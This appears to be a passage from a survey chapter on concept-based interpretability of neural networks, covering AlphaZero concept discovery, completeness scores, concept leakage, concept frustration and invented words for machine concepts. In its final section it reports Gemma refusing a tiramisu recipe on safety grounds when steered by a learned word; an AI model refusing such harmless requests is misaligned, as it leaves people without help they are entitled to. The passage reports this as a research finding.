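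The standard example of a shifted boundary is a neuron that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activation tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that calling it the "sentiment neuron" hides how it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment, but they don't say what those differences are. The boundary of the "coff" feature is better documented. It includes coffins and depends on spelling.

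Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a way to tell when a mismatch matters. A person translates the network's input into familiar terms and works out the answer from those. The network is interpretable to that person if the result always agrees with the translation of the network's own answer:

translation(network(x)) = person(translation(x))

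Suppose a network receives a 0 or a 1 and outputs whether the digit is even. If the translation calls both digits "one", the person gets the same description each time, so they can't reproduce the network's two different answers.

By this standard, a split does no harm if the network treats both parts alike. In *Sokoban* the network treats them differently, because a near push and a distant push affect its next move differently. If the network merges two things that the list separates, a person can still predict its answers correctly, but the explanation will attribute to the network a distinction it doesn't make.

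### Chess ideas that human games lack

A concept missing from the designer's list is the hardest mismatch to find, because nobody can write a label for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search records the line AlphaZero preferred and others it rated lower.

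The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two. If z⁺ comes from a step in the preferred line and z⁻ from the same step in a worse one, then

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

should hold at every step. For a plan that avoids something, the inequality is reversed. Among the vectors that meet these conditions, the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. This requires no human labels, but the researchers still decided that a concept is a direction and that one concept explains each plan.

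The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The concepts behind such disagreements probably formed late in training. Many of the concept vectors found from these positions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters to remove these.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that fit the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Students trained on a concept's positions learned more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also did better on random test positions, so part of the gain may have come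 from the chosen positions being better training material in general.

The second filter measured novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild v from k directions of each set:

novelty = error with human-game directions − error with AlphaZero-game directions

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. This score measures what appears in games, so an idea that people know but rarely get to carry out could also pass.

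In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares farther along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice loses. In another position that illustrates the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two plans have in common.

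Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn such concepts from examples. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
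| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but with this many gains, ties and losses it must be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven.

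The grandmasters also lacked a comparison group that studied random positions, which the student networks had. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers raise. The study is still good evidence that a network can contain useful ideas that are rare in human play, and that experts can begin to learn these ideas without having names for them. It is weaker evidence that each vector is a single variable in AlphaZero's computation. Testing that would require changing the activations along v and checking whether AlphaZero's plans change as predicted.

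### How much a list leaves out

Researchers can detect missing information without knowing what it is. Yeh and colleagues introduced a *completeness score*, which measures how well the listed concepts alone predict the correct answers:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

To compute completeness, they train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, and feed those to the original network's later layers. The film-review network had an accuracy of about 90%. Its four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, so if chance is 50%, the concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 89%.

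A low score doesn't show how many concepts are missing. Suppose the output depends on whether an odd number of ten independent yes-or-no concepts are true. Someone who knows nine of them can still only guess, so a list of those nine scores 0. Adding the tenth raises the score to 1.

Later versions change what the score measures or how to calculate it. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a simple formula for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, which avoids training the extra network. Suppose a *Pong* policy moves down in 90% of the frames where the ball is lower than its paddle and up in 70% of the other frames, and both cases are equally common. Someone who knew only whether the ball was lower could predict the move correctly 80% of the time, so the score is 0.8 before any adjustment for chance.

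*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) uses the network's own outputs as the target instead of the correct answers. This is better suited to explaining a network that makes mistakes. The paper also proves that

completeness error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L limits how much the later layers can magnify a change in the activations. If a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations perfectly, its code must therefore contain everything needed to predict the output. The reverse isn't true, since a list can predict the output without rebuilding the rest of the activations.

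All these scores measure information, and a list can contain the right information under the wrong descriptions. The two *Pong* analysts would have equally complete lists, though one uses the ball's height and the other its distance from the paddle. A list with both paddles but no ball would also score close to 1 on ordinary frames, even for a policy that follows only the ball.

Leakage can also make an incomplete list look complete. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares bottleneck networks trained on complete and incomplete lists of concepts. When training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, both kinds of network were about equally accurate at the task, because the listed concepts carried the missing information. Accuracy with the incomplete list fell only when that weight was high.

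Replacing a bottleneck's mistaken concept values with the true ones should improve its answers, so making these corrections by hand can expose the problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that corrections did not improve the answers of several leaky bird-identification networks when the concept list was incomplete. With a fuller list of 112 concepts, corrections helped every network, though some only slightly.

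### When listed concepts contradict each other

A missing concept can also distort the relations between the listed ones. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving toward one pole means moving away from the other. Diving into the ocean brings the traveler closer to both, which the traveler can't make sense of without the concept of depth.

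Their measure starts with the directions in activation space that a bottleneck network learns for two listed concepts, q₁ and q₂. It compares these with a direction d that a sparse autoencoder found without labels. The three are frustrated if

sign(sim(q₁, q₂)) ≠ sign(sim(q₁, d) × sim(q₂, d))

Suppose two listed concepts have a similarity of −0.2 with each other, but each has a similarity of 0.6 with d. The two concepts oppose each other, yet both agree with d. The strength of this frustration is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For each pair of listed concepts, the method uses the d that gives the strongest contradiction, then averages over all pairs.

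To compute the similarity between two directions, the researchers train a separate classifier on the same activations and give more weight to directions that affect its answer in uncertain cases, instead of using the ordinary angle. If that classifier is linear, the same direction matters in every case, so the frustration is always zero. The measure can therefore find a contradiction only when the classifier is sensitive to different directions in different cases.

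Parisini and colleagues generated 600 synthetic datasets in which hidden concepts reinforced the relations between the listed concepts, opposed them or were independent of them. The frustration score was highest when the hidden concepts opposed those relations, while a version of the score based on ordinary angles didn't reliably show the difference. Bottleneck networks were also less accurate in the opposing case than in the other two. The unrestricted classifier did about equally well with opposing and reinforcing concepts, so the task hadn't become harder.

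They also tested the measure on 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both occur with strong emotion. One bottleneck network learned only the two kinds of sentiment, and another also learned emotional intensity. Adding intensity changed the directions learned for positive and negative sentiment, and the frustration between them fell. A test on distinguishing gulls from terns in photographs gave a similar result.

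Both differences were barely significant, at p = 0.0488, and came from ten overlapping divisions of the same data. The researchers had also picked sets of three concepts they already knew were frustrated. The results show that the measure can respond to a known gap, but finding an unknown one would be a harder test.

A missing concept that fits the existing relations produces no frustration. In ordinary *Pong*, the enemy paddle's height relates to the agent's paddle in the same way as the ball's height does. A list without the enemy paddle would therefore probably look consistent, even for a policy that follows that paddle.

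### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a general reason why networks and people might end up with similar concepts. Most details of a physical system have little effect on anything far away, so a few summary quantities are enough for most predictions. For example, predicting how a gas will push a piston requires knowing its pressure, not the position of every molecule. On this hypothesis, many kinds of learner will find the same summaries, because they depend on how the world works and not on who is studying it.

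The related Platonic representation hypothesis is that different networks represent the world more similarly as they improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the core hypotheses of research on how networks work internally.

Chess provides some of the best evidence for agreement between networks and people. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, even though it had never seen a human game or been rewarded for playing like a human. Many of these concepts became readable in the same period of training when its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. Yuan and Søgaard found a close match between different Othello models, which also fits the hypothesis, but those models all learned from the same kinds of move sequences.

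Even if the hypothesis is right, it may not apply to a narrowly trained policy. Anyone who has to predict many different games would naturally track a ball. But an agent that only plays ordinary *Pong* can do just as well by tracking the enemy paddle, so its training does little to favor tracking the ball.

### Reasons to expect different ones

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, though they accept that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human ability. Their main example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and people still don't understand the general idea behind it. They also point out that small, meaningless changes to a prompt can completely change a language model's answer.

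Superhuman performance alone is weak evidence that a network has new concepts. Schut and colleagues note that it can also come from faster calculation or from new ways of combining familiar knowledge. Their own chess examples partly fit the second explanation, since grandmasters already knew many of the elements and were surprised by the combination.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Their probes could read human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The researchers describe the deeper representations as "alien". We would also expect this drop if the later layers discarded information that the network had already used, or encoded it in a form that the probes couldn't read,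 as happened with black and white in Othello.

Evidence from vision suggests that better networks aren't automatically easier for people to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), 377 people studied features that sparse autoencoders had found in six image networks. In one task, they clicked where they thought a feature would be active in a new picture. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a network trained on labeled images and 71 to 80 for four widely used networks of similar size, including DINOv2 and CLIP. A network's performance on other tasks didn't predict how well people understood its features, but its agreement with people about broad categories did.

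The labeled network probably had an advantage, because people supplied the categories it learned and the researchers chose features that mattered for sorting images into those categories. The study tested whether people understood the features, not whether they already had those concepts. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although that network had the lowest score on the clicking task. So a designer's sense that a feature has an obvious name is a poor guide to whether the name is right.

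### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't share. Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of the answers the word should produce. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

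To learn a concept from Gemma, researchers had it score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new version of the word "good" on the contrast between the best and worst answers. When asked for an "extremely good" answer using the new word, Gemma wrote effusively. When asked for the opposite, it refused a request for a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. Its average scores for the two kinds of answer differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, but the refusal revealed something about Gemma's standard that the ordinary word "good" would not suggest.

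In a larger follow-up study, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues mostly taught Gemma new words for human concepts, such as flattery and short answers. On average, the words moved its behavior 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma to describe each word in English and used the description in its place. The descriptions moved its behavior 83% of the way, so ordinary language was often nearly as effective, though it took more words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had anticipated this objection and argued that long descriptions are hard to combine, whereas a word like "house" can become part of "houseboat" and "courthouse".

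The descriptions failed for one of the seven concepts. A word that made Gemma use "like" far more often reached 103%, slightly overshooting the examples, while Gemma's description of it reached 32%. The concept is easy to state in English, so the problem was Gemma's description, not the available vocabulary.
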